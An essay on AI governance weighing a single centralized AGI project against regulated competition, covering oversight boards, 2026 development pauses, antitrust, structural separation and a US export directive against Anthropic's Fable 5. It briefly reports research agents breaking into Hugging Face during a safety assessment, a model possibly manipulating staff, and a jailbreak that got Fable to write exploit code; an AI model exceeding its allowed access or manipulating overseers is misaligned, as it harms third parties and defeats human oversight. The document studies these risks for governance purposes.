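A monopoly's supporters can try to limit its power with internal checks. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse describes a detailed set of checks in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She takes no position on whether the government should create such a project, and she sets aside the concentration of power, so her checks mainly address accidents and loss of control.

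Congress would establish a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or refuse the project's main decisions. Each model would have to pass checkpoints before pre-training, before post-training and before internal use, and again whenever it gained access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the next step was safe. The project could take that step only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

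Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately through a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The President could also order a halt. An internal audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. This second team would not decide how to manage the risks, because people who have to weigh safety against other goals may let those goals influence their estimates.

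Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. She thinks a single project could keep to its own limits more easily than competing companies can. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

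Hadshar and Davidson object that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. A company that withholds its best model loses sales to its rivals, but a monopoly has no rivals, so only the law, and officials willing to enforce it, would make it share. They ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a partial answer in one of her models for the board, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The President appoints its members, but the Senate must confirm them, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. These rules would slow a President who wanted a compliant board, but they would not help much against one who disregarded the board altogether, since no other developer would have comparable systems.

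The objection is limited, however, because careful training depends on policy whether there is one developer or five. Competition gives a company a reason to sell access to its models, but it can also give the company a reason to skip a checkpoint. Congress could abolish a regulator of several companies as easily as the board of a single project. But the companies could still test one another's models and publicize what they found, while nobody outside the single project could do the same without its board.

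Most of these checks do not require a monopoly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the closest analogy to her board may be the five-member commission that heads the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That agency oversees 54 nuclear power plants. A similar board could apply her checkpoints to five AI companies. It would have more to review and might know less about each company's work, but it would not be part of the organization whose models it judged.

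### The pauses of 2026

Regulated competition can substitute for a monopoly only if several developers can slow down at the same time. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The 1,134 initial signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

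After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and suspended work on Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. On September 12, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower progress but not a complete halt. He wanted companies to spend enough time aligning and testing their most capable models before releasing them or using them to train successors. As a first step, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies. He also wanted rivals to coordinate their pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, joined the call the same day.

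Then, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January. The company wanted stronger safeguards first. No incident had prompted the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws. Smaller research runs continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said the delay might last longer if progress on security was unsatisfactory.

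These pauses show that a company can slow down without a law or a monopoly. Investors at least did not treat a six-week pause as a disaster. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 percent on the day of its announcement, two weeks after going public, though they had fallen the week before.

These two pauses are weak evidence about longer ones. The companies stopped at different times, each for its own reasons, and neither pause required other companies to stop. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company that paused alone for half a year would probably fall behind. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse a joint slowdown. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous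 product. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone who isn't a customer, as it did at Hugging Face.

Amodei himself now says that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. He has asked Congress to let the government halt the development of models that are too powerful to contain, and to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. UA.News reports that for the first 14 days after training, a company could use a new model for safety work but not for any research meant to increase capabilities. These delays would apply to every developer and would slow the feedback that might cause an intelligence explosion. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman instead proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities and raising that limit as safety methods improve. They did not specify what the government should do or what would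 happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

### Why companies cannot simply agree

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors that reduce output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement, and that existing protection for cooperative research covers it only partly. That suspicion would be reasonable, because each new generation of models costs more to build, and companies might profit by agreeing to build fewer, whether or not that made AI safer.

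Cooperation can make products worse. European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required, which cost them about a billion dollars in fines, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. AI companies that agreed on a common safety standard might also agree not to exceed it.

Lawyers disagree about whether a slowdown would be illegal. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are lawful. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies have described their plans in a risky way. He says they could instead have emphasized joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence.

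In his September essay, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that his company had already worked on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk. He may be right about talking, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the government's 2014 cybersecurity policy, which gives companies some assurance that they can share technical details of threats, does not settle whether they can agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*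 (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 7, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Four subscribers to AI services have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had already agreed to slow down, which made paid subscriptions less valuable.

None of this supports a monopoly. Antitrust law is an obstacle to private agreements, but companies could each obey a mandatory waiting period without agreeing on anything. Merging all the frontier developers would raise a much larger antitrust problem than a shared pause would.

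But the binding rules that would make a monopoly unnecessary are still mostly missing. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes federal bills that would require independent audits and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none of the bills has become law. Illinois will require annual audits, but not until 2028. Hadshar and Davidson list weak regulation as one of the ways they might be wrong, since several lightly regulated companies could turn out worse than one well-run project. They also point out that good regulation and a good monopoly both depend on a competent government, so a country that fails at one will probably fail at the other.

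The President might be able to create a monopoly without new legislation. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. A government project could use those powers to take most of the available computing power, although it is disputed whether the law would allow this without approval from Congress or the courts. A project that began this way would have no board with binding authority, because only Congress could grant it.

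## Can one layer be concentrated while the others stay dispersed?

A government that did create a single project could try to make it less dangerous by limiting its role. Tom Davidson, who doubts the case for merging Western developers, sketched such a design in the online discussion of Forethought's note on the subject. In his design, one body would control an early stage of development, and competing companies would handle all the later stages.

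### The Pre-Training Project

Davidson's "Pre-Training Project" would pre-train models and assess whether they could cause a global catastrophe. It could also do the post-training that this work requires, including turning models into agents that help with AI research. The law would bar it from doing anything else, and outsiders would monitor it closely. More than five companies would then fine-tune its models (train them further for particular purposes), add the software that lets them use tools, sell access to them, and check the safety of each use.

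The ban would remove several sources of power. The Project could not charge the public monopoly prices, steer the technology towards its own profit, or spend its earnings on lobbying. Competing companies would have a reason to get the technology to customers cheaply. The Project would also have no Western rival to race, because nobody else could increase the "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better methods) used in pre-training. Davidson adds that someone still has to work out whether the limits on the Project would hold.

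Following one model from training to sale shows where they might fail. The Project's managers decide when to train it, how large to make it and what data to use. The companies have little influence at this stage because they cannot train a substitute. Whoever appoints the managers and pays for the chips has much more influence.

The Project then has to do some post-training to find out what the model can do. Until the handover, only the Project has a working version of its newest model, and it may use that version for AI research. The scheme therefore concentrates internal use completely.

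The Project's internal use of agents is the design's most serious weakness. Agents that speed up work on the next model widen the gap between the Project and everyone else, even if the Project never sells anything. An agent that can write research code can probably also look for flaws in other people's software. The ban on outside activities would therefore depend on what the staff tell the agents to do, whether the agents obey, and who reads the records. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a safety assessment, which is one of the Project's permitted jobs.

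If the Project then hands each company the weights, the companies can search the model for a secret loyalty and keep using it whatever the Project does later. But each company would have to guard its copy. With the one-in-three chance of theft assumed earlier for each target, the Project and six companies would together face about a 94 percent chance of at least one theft, compared with 33 percent for the Project alone. The Project could instead keep the weights and let the companies fine-tune and run the model on the Project's computers. That would make theft harder, but the Project could cut off any company and might see what all of them were building.

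With no competitor pushing it to release new models promptly, the Project could withhold its best ones from the companies it supplies. If the Project's own agents were two generations ahead of the models it released, those companies would still compete over products but could do little to check what the Project was doing.

The Project could also capture much of the industry's profit. Even if many companies sold to the public, none could buy the underlying model elsewhere, so the Project could raise its fee until they had little profit left. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set the fee, or taxpayers would have to fund the Project.

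The number of companies might also shrink. A commenter in the discussion imagines that preparing to sell a model costs $10 million and a sole seller would earn $100 million. If several developers sell similar models, competition pushes the price down to the cost of running them, and each developer loses its $10 million. The commenter doubts that this would stop companies from selling, since a basic service may cost little to set up and customers don't always choose the best offer. But companies that all start from the same model would differ even less, and some would probably want to merge. Keeping more than five companies would require an antitrust authority willing to block mergers.

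The boundary between the Project and the companies is also hard to fix. OpenAI's o1 showed that a model can gain much of its capability after pre-training. If companies could spend without limit on post-training, they could race one another there, and the Project would never have assessed the results. To prevent this, someone would have to approve large post-training runs. If the Project did so, it would gain authority over its customers' products. A separate regulator would have to be the kind of licensing body that could also have supervised several developers.

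Even with these leaks, the design is better than a monopoly that also sells its own products. Several companies would employ people who understand advanced models and have a commercial reason to complain about late or inferior versions. But they would be weaker than independent developers because they would all depend on the Project for their next model.

### Spreading ownership

Another approach leaves development with companies but spreads their ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the company or companies that build AGI. Rival powers such as China could invest too, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. Bostrom hopes this would give investors everywhere a reason to protect the company's property rights, and that rival governments would feel less need to race against the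 company or sabotage it.

This model can separate votes from profits. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns part of the profits, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares. The company might restrict Class B and C shares to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and give the Class C shares to its founders. If it issued 900 million Class A shares and one million Class C shares, all with the same dividend, the Class C holders would have about 53 percent of the votes and 0.1 percent of the profits.

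Bostrom compares open investment with a nationalized American project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans, who are 4.2 percent of humanity. He concludes that open investment would spread both financial gains and influence more equally. The figures support his conclusion about financial gains, but influence could be much less equal than income if founders hold Class C shares.

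The company would decide what to build, whom to serve and at what price. The host government could block a dangerous development or product, but would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom calls this "a kind of dual veto" because both would hold significant power.

A dual veto requires two independent actors, but Bostrom gives reasons to expect them to grow closer. He thinks ordinary rule-making would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, so the government might need officials inside the company, a permanent oversight board or even a joint venture. In the version with a single company, the government might also subsidize it, restrict its competitors' access to chips, and let it buy those competitors despite antitrust law. Officials who had spent years helping the company win might be reluctant to stop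 it.

Other countries could hold part of the veto through the hardware. Bostrom suggests giving each country a cryptographic key for sending regular signed messages to the company's data centers, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could halt the data centers by withholding their messages, but no single country could. This is meant to deter the host government from seizing the company, so the device enforcing the rule would have to survive that government's attempt to remove it.

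Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. Ownership can be widely spread in either case, so wide ownership doesn't determine how concentrated development is. A shareholder in Brazil may profit from a monopoly but have no more power than a customer to restrain it.

### Separating Europe's electricity grids

The European Union has long used structural separation, a rule that bars the operator of one layer of an industry from operating in another. Electricity suits such a rule because a country usually needs only one high-voltage grid, while many competing power stations and suppliers can use it. A company that owns both the grid and power stations can favour its own stations by obstructing rivals' access to the grid.

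The European Commission's *Evaluation Report covering the Evaluation of the EU's regulatory framework* (2016) describes how the EU needed three attempts to separate grids from their owners' other businesses. A 1996 law required grid owners to keep separate accounts and appoint separate managers for the grid. A 2003 law required them to put the grid in a separate legal company, though the same parent could still own both businesses. An inquiry from 2005 to 2007 then found that established companies were systematically using their grids to avoid competition. According to De Vries, De Joode and Hakvoort (2009), the inquiry identified unequal access as the immediate harm and too little investment in infrastructure as the long-term one.

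CEER (2007), an association of European energy regulators, argued that no company in the competitive parts of the industry should have undue influence over a network operator. It also warned that separating the two would remove only one obstacle to investment, leaving others such as land-use permits. The 2009 law that followed let countries choose among three models for their transmission grids, each with a rough equivalent in AI.

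| Model | Who owns the grid | Who runs the grid | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership unbundling | A company in which no producer or supplier has a majority share | The same company | The Pre-Training Project and the companies that sell its models have no controlling owner in common |
| Independent system operator | An energy company may keep it | An independent company, which also controls maintenance and investment | One body trains the model; an independent company holds the weights and serves every seller |
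| Independent transmission operator | An energy company, through a subsidiary | The subsidiary, which has to take important decisions independently | A developer sells its own products and supplies competitors through a subsidiary |

The European Commission concluded in 2016 that the stricter rules had helped competition and limited the exclusion of rivals. Markets were generally less concentrated than in 2009. But the Commission was judging a law it had proposed. The same package had also strengthened regulators and cross-border trade, so separation alone can't explain the improvement. Household prices still rose, which the Commission attributes to network charges, taxes and levies.

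Separation also took continuous enforcement. The Commission opened proceedings against 19 member states that had not fully incorporated the electricity law into national legislation by the deadline. By July 2016, its later checks had led to eight more cases over possible breaches of the market rules, and it had issued more than 100 opinions on whether particular grid operators were independent enough. CEER's *Status Review on the implementation of TSO unbundling* lists some of the ways a parent company can regain influence over a grid operator, including through shared branding, staff, money and investment decisions.

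Economists disagree about how much full separation of ownership adds. *The arguments for and against ownership unbundling*, a Cambridge review written before the 2009 law, found the statistical evidence weak, because there were few studies and countries had introduced several reforms at once. It found the case studies compelling, and concluded that ownership unbundling of transmission was a key part of the most successful reforms. Other economists saw no benefit beyond what legal separation had achieved. Some warned that generators might merge after a split, making the competitive layer more concentrated.

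The costs are just as hard to isolate. Brunekreeft (2008) modelled some 15 effects for Germany alone in *Ownership Unbundling in Electricity Markets*, covering competition, links with neighbouring grids and costs. In its assessment of the 2009 law, the UK government expected no benefits it could express in money. Owners had already fully separated more than 90 percent of Britain's transmission assets, and the Commission accepted that the exceptions, such as Scotland's electricity grid, worked well. Sabolić argues in *Electricity transmission and EU rules for energy sector* that the economic results of the three models depend critically on the regulatory function. A weaker separation may therefore be enough where the regulator is strong.

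The European record supports the idea that one layer can be a monopoly while others remain competitive, but reform was slow. Thirteen years passed between the first law and the third, and consumers paid unnecessarily high prices, though Europe could still correct the mistake. Davidson's Project might go through many generations of models in that time. The Project could also use its agents to develop AI far ahead of everyone else's, whereas a grid operator can't use the electricity it carries to gain a similar lead.

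### How licensing can favour incumbents

A country that wants many developers under one set of safety rules may find that the rules reduce their number, partly because some compliance costs are fixed. If audits, security and legal work cost $20 million a year, they take up 0.4 percent of a developer's budget if it spends $5 billion a year, but 40 percent if it spends $50 million. Bostrom estimates that an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might pay around $100 million a year to comply with American stock-market rules, which he considers relatively insignificant for a company of that size.

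Licensing adds delay and gives the regulator discretion. A new company may have to persuade investors to fund it before it has a licence, and then apply for one without a model to test. An established developer can apply with years of test results and staff who helped write the standards. The regulator also needs expertise found mostly in the companies it regulates, so it may come to see their methods as the only safe ones.

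*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges much of this, although it is open to licensing. The white paper, whose contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, would reserve licences for the riskiest activities and only where other methods seemed inadequate. It concedes that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that obtain licences, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even if the regulator has enough expertise.

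Proposed safeguards include subsidies to help smaller organizations comply, powers to act against abuses of market dominance, and public support for wide access to low-risk AI. Proposals to keep companies from capturing the regulator include independent experts, rotating posts, and a waiting period before its staff can work for a company they regulated. Most of these measures cost money or need separate powers, and a legislature could easily pass the licensing requirement without them.

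A government can also use licensing to create a monopoly deliberately. Bostrom notes that the United States could make it illegal to run an AGI project without a licence, then license only one company. If an existing licensing law gave officials enough discretion, the government might not need new legislation to do this.

The usual response to concerns about small developers is to exempt them. Anderljung and colleagues observe that computing is expensive, so a threshold such as 10^26 operations roughly tracks a developer's ability to pay. Under the assumptions used earlier, a training run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million, and $5 million of compliance work would add less than 4 percent.

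A fixed threshold protects small developers less as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing fell by a third each year, the same run would cost about $18 million after five years, and the $5 million would add more than a quarter to that cost. A legislature could raise the threshold to compensate, but safety may require lowering it as training methods improve. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a formula could lower the threshold over time. That would bring even smaller developers under the rules.

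Another option is to regulate only models that seem likely to surpass the best ones already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. Newcomers could then match those models without a licence. But it is hard to predict before training which models will surpass them, since a better algorithm or dataset can make a small model unexpectedly capable.

No threshold exempts a newcomer that wants to build frontier models. Such a company would need to raise hundreds of millions of dollars anyway, so compliance costs alone are unlikely to keep it out, but a slow or biased regulator might.

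What happened in the United States in 2025 and 2026 does not show how strong these effects are. Licensing cannot explain the dominance of a few companies, since no federal law required a licence to train a model. The state laws on large developers are too recent to show much about their effect on new entrants. Anthropic's pause gives some idea of how many people serious precautions can require. If a law required every developer to move as many people to safety and security work as Anthropic did, a company with 100 employees could not comply.

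### When separation is stable

Separation is more likely to last if the organization that holds the concentrated layer gains nothing by entering the others. The Pre-Training Project should not own a company that sells its models or be controlled by one. Someone else should set the Project's fees or budget.

The dispersed companies also need a way to survive a dispute with their supplier. An independent custodian could hold the weights, much as an independent operator can run a grid that it doesn't own. It would give every qualified company the same version on the same day and keep older models available, so the Project could not put a company out of business by withholding the next model. The custodian would need strong security and strict limits on its power to refuse service.

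Outsiders have to be able to notice a violation while they can still reverse it. An energy regulator can compare how long different power stations wait for a connection, but an inspector checking whether a research agent is doing permitted work would need continuous access to its records and enough knowledge to understand them. Forethought's warning about policy limits also applies, because a government that benefits from a violation may not enforce the rule.

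If the aim is to centralize rules while keeping development dispersed, the licensing law matters most. It should entitle every applicant that meets published standards to a licence within a fixed time, with no cap on the number of licences. The regulator should have to give reasons for refusing a licence, and the applicant should be able to challenge those reasons in court. This kind of separation is easier to maintain than Davidson's because a regulator that trains no models has no product to protect.

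The Pre-Training Project has a harder problem, because its research agents could make it more powerful over time. Outside inspectors who understood frontier research and had the authority to stop a run would have to limit how the project used those agents. Watching one project would take fewer inspectors than watching five. But a country that could build such an inspectorate could expand it to cover several developers, and would then have much less reason to give one of them a monopoly on pre-training.

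## Should an overseer only stop development, or also direct it?

An inspectorate that could stop any developer's training run would itself be powerful, so a country that creates one has to decide whether to give it only a veto or directive power as well. A veto is the authority to stop or refuse an activity, while directive power is the authority to decide what developers build, for whom, and how people use it. An overseer with only a veto can reject a model but can't order a different one.

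### What each power lets its holder gain

A veto over AI development cannot by itself give an overseer a system that serves him. Suppose an official wants to use AI to keep his party in office. If he can direct development, he can tell a developer to train a model that is secretly loyal to him, give it to the police and keep it from the opposition. A veto would let him stop a hundred training runs, but he would still have no loyal model unless somebody else built one.

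An overseer that can only stop development can still do harm. An official could withdraw a model that his opponents rely on, and a government that already has the best model could stay ahead by refusing to approve anyone else's.

A bare veto can also be too weak. An overseer that finds a flaw usually wants the developer to fix it, not to abandon the model. The FAA, for example, told airlines what they had to do to return the MD-11 to service. Such conditions seem acceptable if the overseer names a danger and requires the developer to remove it. An overseer might reasonably demand evidence that the public can't get a model to write working cyberattacks, but it should not demand free access for the interior ministry. A government that wants a particular AI system can pay a company to make it, as it would for a ship, without using its safety powers.

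### How a veto becomes directive

Suppose a developer has already trained a model. It would earn $10 billion from the version it wants to sell, $6 billion from a version that an official prefers, and nothing if it sells neither. The official can't order the second version, but he can refuse the first and say what he would approve. The developer will probably accept, because $6 billion is better than nothing. If the official can refuse for any reason, he can keep asking for concessions until the model is worth almost nothing to the developer.

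He can also refuse selectively. If he rejects four of five developers and approves the one whose owner he trusts, he has chosen who will build the technology, even though he gave no orders. An official can similarly apply a harsh rule to everyone and then exempt his friends, and the harsher the rule, the more an exemption is worth to them.

The four safeguards that would keep licensing open to newcomers also make these trades harder, and equal treatment is a fifth:

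- Published criteria limit what an official can ask for, because a developer that meets them is entitled to approval.
- Written reasons let others check whether a refusal concerned the danger or something else.
- Deadlines keep officials from using delay as pressure. If a company leads its nearest rival by two months, three months of silence costs it as much as a refusal.
- An appeal puts the decision before someone who does not report to the official.
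- Equal treatment means that the same rule covers every model with the same dangerous capability, and that the overseer publishes any exemption.

These safeguards have drawbacks. A developer may learn to pass a published test without making its model safe, and written reasons may reveal a weakness to attackers. A dangerous model could also remain in use during an appeal. A law could address this by letting the overseer stop a model at once, with the order lapsing after, say, 14 days unless the developer has received written reasons and a chance to challenge them.

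### The June 2 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary pre-release review process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get early access so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

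An earlier draft reportedly set the period at up to 90 days. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says the White House pulled that draft on May 21, after the President reportedly worried it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors.

The order gives the government no veto. It expressly does not authorize a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model, and participating developers still decide when to release. But it goes further than a veto in one respect, because officials help choose who gets early access. They therefore influence who can find and repair software flaws first, and a bank they leave out has to wait. This gives officials a small amount of power to direct deployment, and the order contains no criteria for choosing partners beyond the general aim of security.

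Whether the process is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that declines. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not address this. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* suggests that the order's terms may end up in procurement standards and contracts, which would leave companies that sell to the government little choice.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, gave a blunter answer at a House hearing in July. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next frontier developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). The department had used one of those tools on Anthropic ten days after the President signed the order.

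### How Fable 5 disappeared

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The restriction applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

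The letter allowed American citizens to keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. Fable replied just before 9:58 p.m. and was unavailable a minute later. Less than five hours after the letter arrived, a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people was unavailable worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

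The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's account that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

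Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. It argued that if recalling a model for such a flaw became the general standard, essentially all new releases would halt, since no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. In later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

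Anthropic was judging its own case, though other researchers could repeat those tests. If the results are right, attackers could get elsewhere anything they lost. Officials could fairly reply that the bypass mattered as a warning. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards separate Fable from Mythos. But officials would need evidence that a bypass could give access to the dangerous abilities, and the government has published none.

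### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. As legal grounds, Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

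The second ground fits poorly with a ban that covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

Anthropic also probably doesn't export anything when a foreigner sends Fable a prompt and gets a reply. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives only an answer, not the model's weights, design or source code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators think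 BIS lacks that power now.

The government's best counterargument is probably that enough access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because of distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that engineers can laboriously reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States does not cover object code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government on June 23, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the department's statutory authority.

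### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and customers had it back the next day. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government over which other partners could have Mythos.

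By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for harmful requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with official testers, and provide significant computing power for government testing and research. It would also create teams to work on "shared government priorities". Lutnick said the two sides had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

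The classifier addressed the danger the government had raised, and early testing might prevent a similar dispute. It is much less clear why a company should have to assign staff to the government's research priorities to bring back a product. Nobody has shown that Lutnick demanded this, and Anthropic says its commitments combine existing work with new proposals of its own. But Anthropic made them while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and after a period in which one official could decide when its best product returned, so that official may not have needed to ask for concessions.

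OpenAI limited a release without any such letter. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the partners as vetted. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Axios reports that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable. The request probably carried more weight because a competitor had just lost its two newest models overnight.

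Neither the order nor the directive had all five safeguards.

| Safeguard | June 2 order | June 12 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The benchmarks are classified | None |
| Written reasons | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | The letter cited laws but gave no details of the danger |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days of access before release to partners | None |
| Appeal | The order creates no right that a company can enforce | A lawsuit |
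| Equal treatment | One threshold, for developers who choose to take part | Two models from one company |

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

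He has a point about speed, because writing a regulation can take months and an attacker may need only hours. That justifies acting on a Friday evening, but not issuing an order with no end date or staying silent about the evidence once the model was offline.

The directive may also have weakened American control in the long run. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries that see Washington cut off access to the best models have a strong reason to build their own or find less restrictive suppliers. If they do, an American veto will cover a smaller share of the world's frontier models.

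### The Pentagon's terms

In June the government stopped Anthropic from supplying a product. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had tried to make the company supply one on different terms.

The Pentagon had been using Claude under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes the Pentagon's position, which was that it would not let a private vendor dictate how it used a tool it had lawfully acquired.

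The Pentagon's argument is serious because voters can remove a President who misuses the military, but they can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit where legislators haven't yet considered what AI makes possible. Anthropic also had only a veto. By refusing, it could keep Claude out of two kinds of work, but it couldn't tell the military what to do instead.

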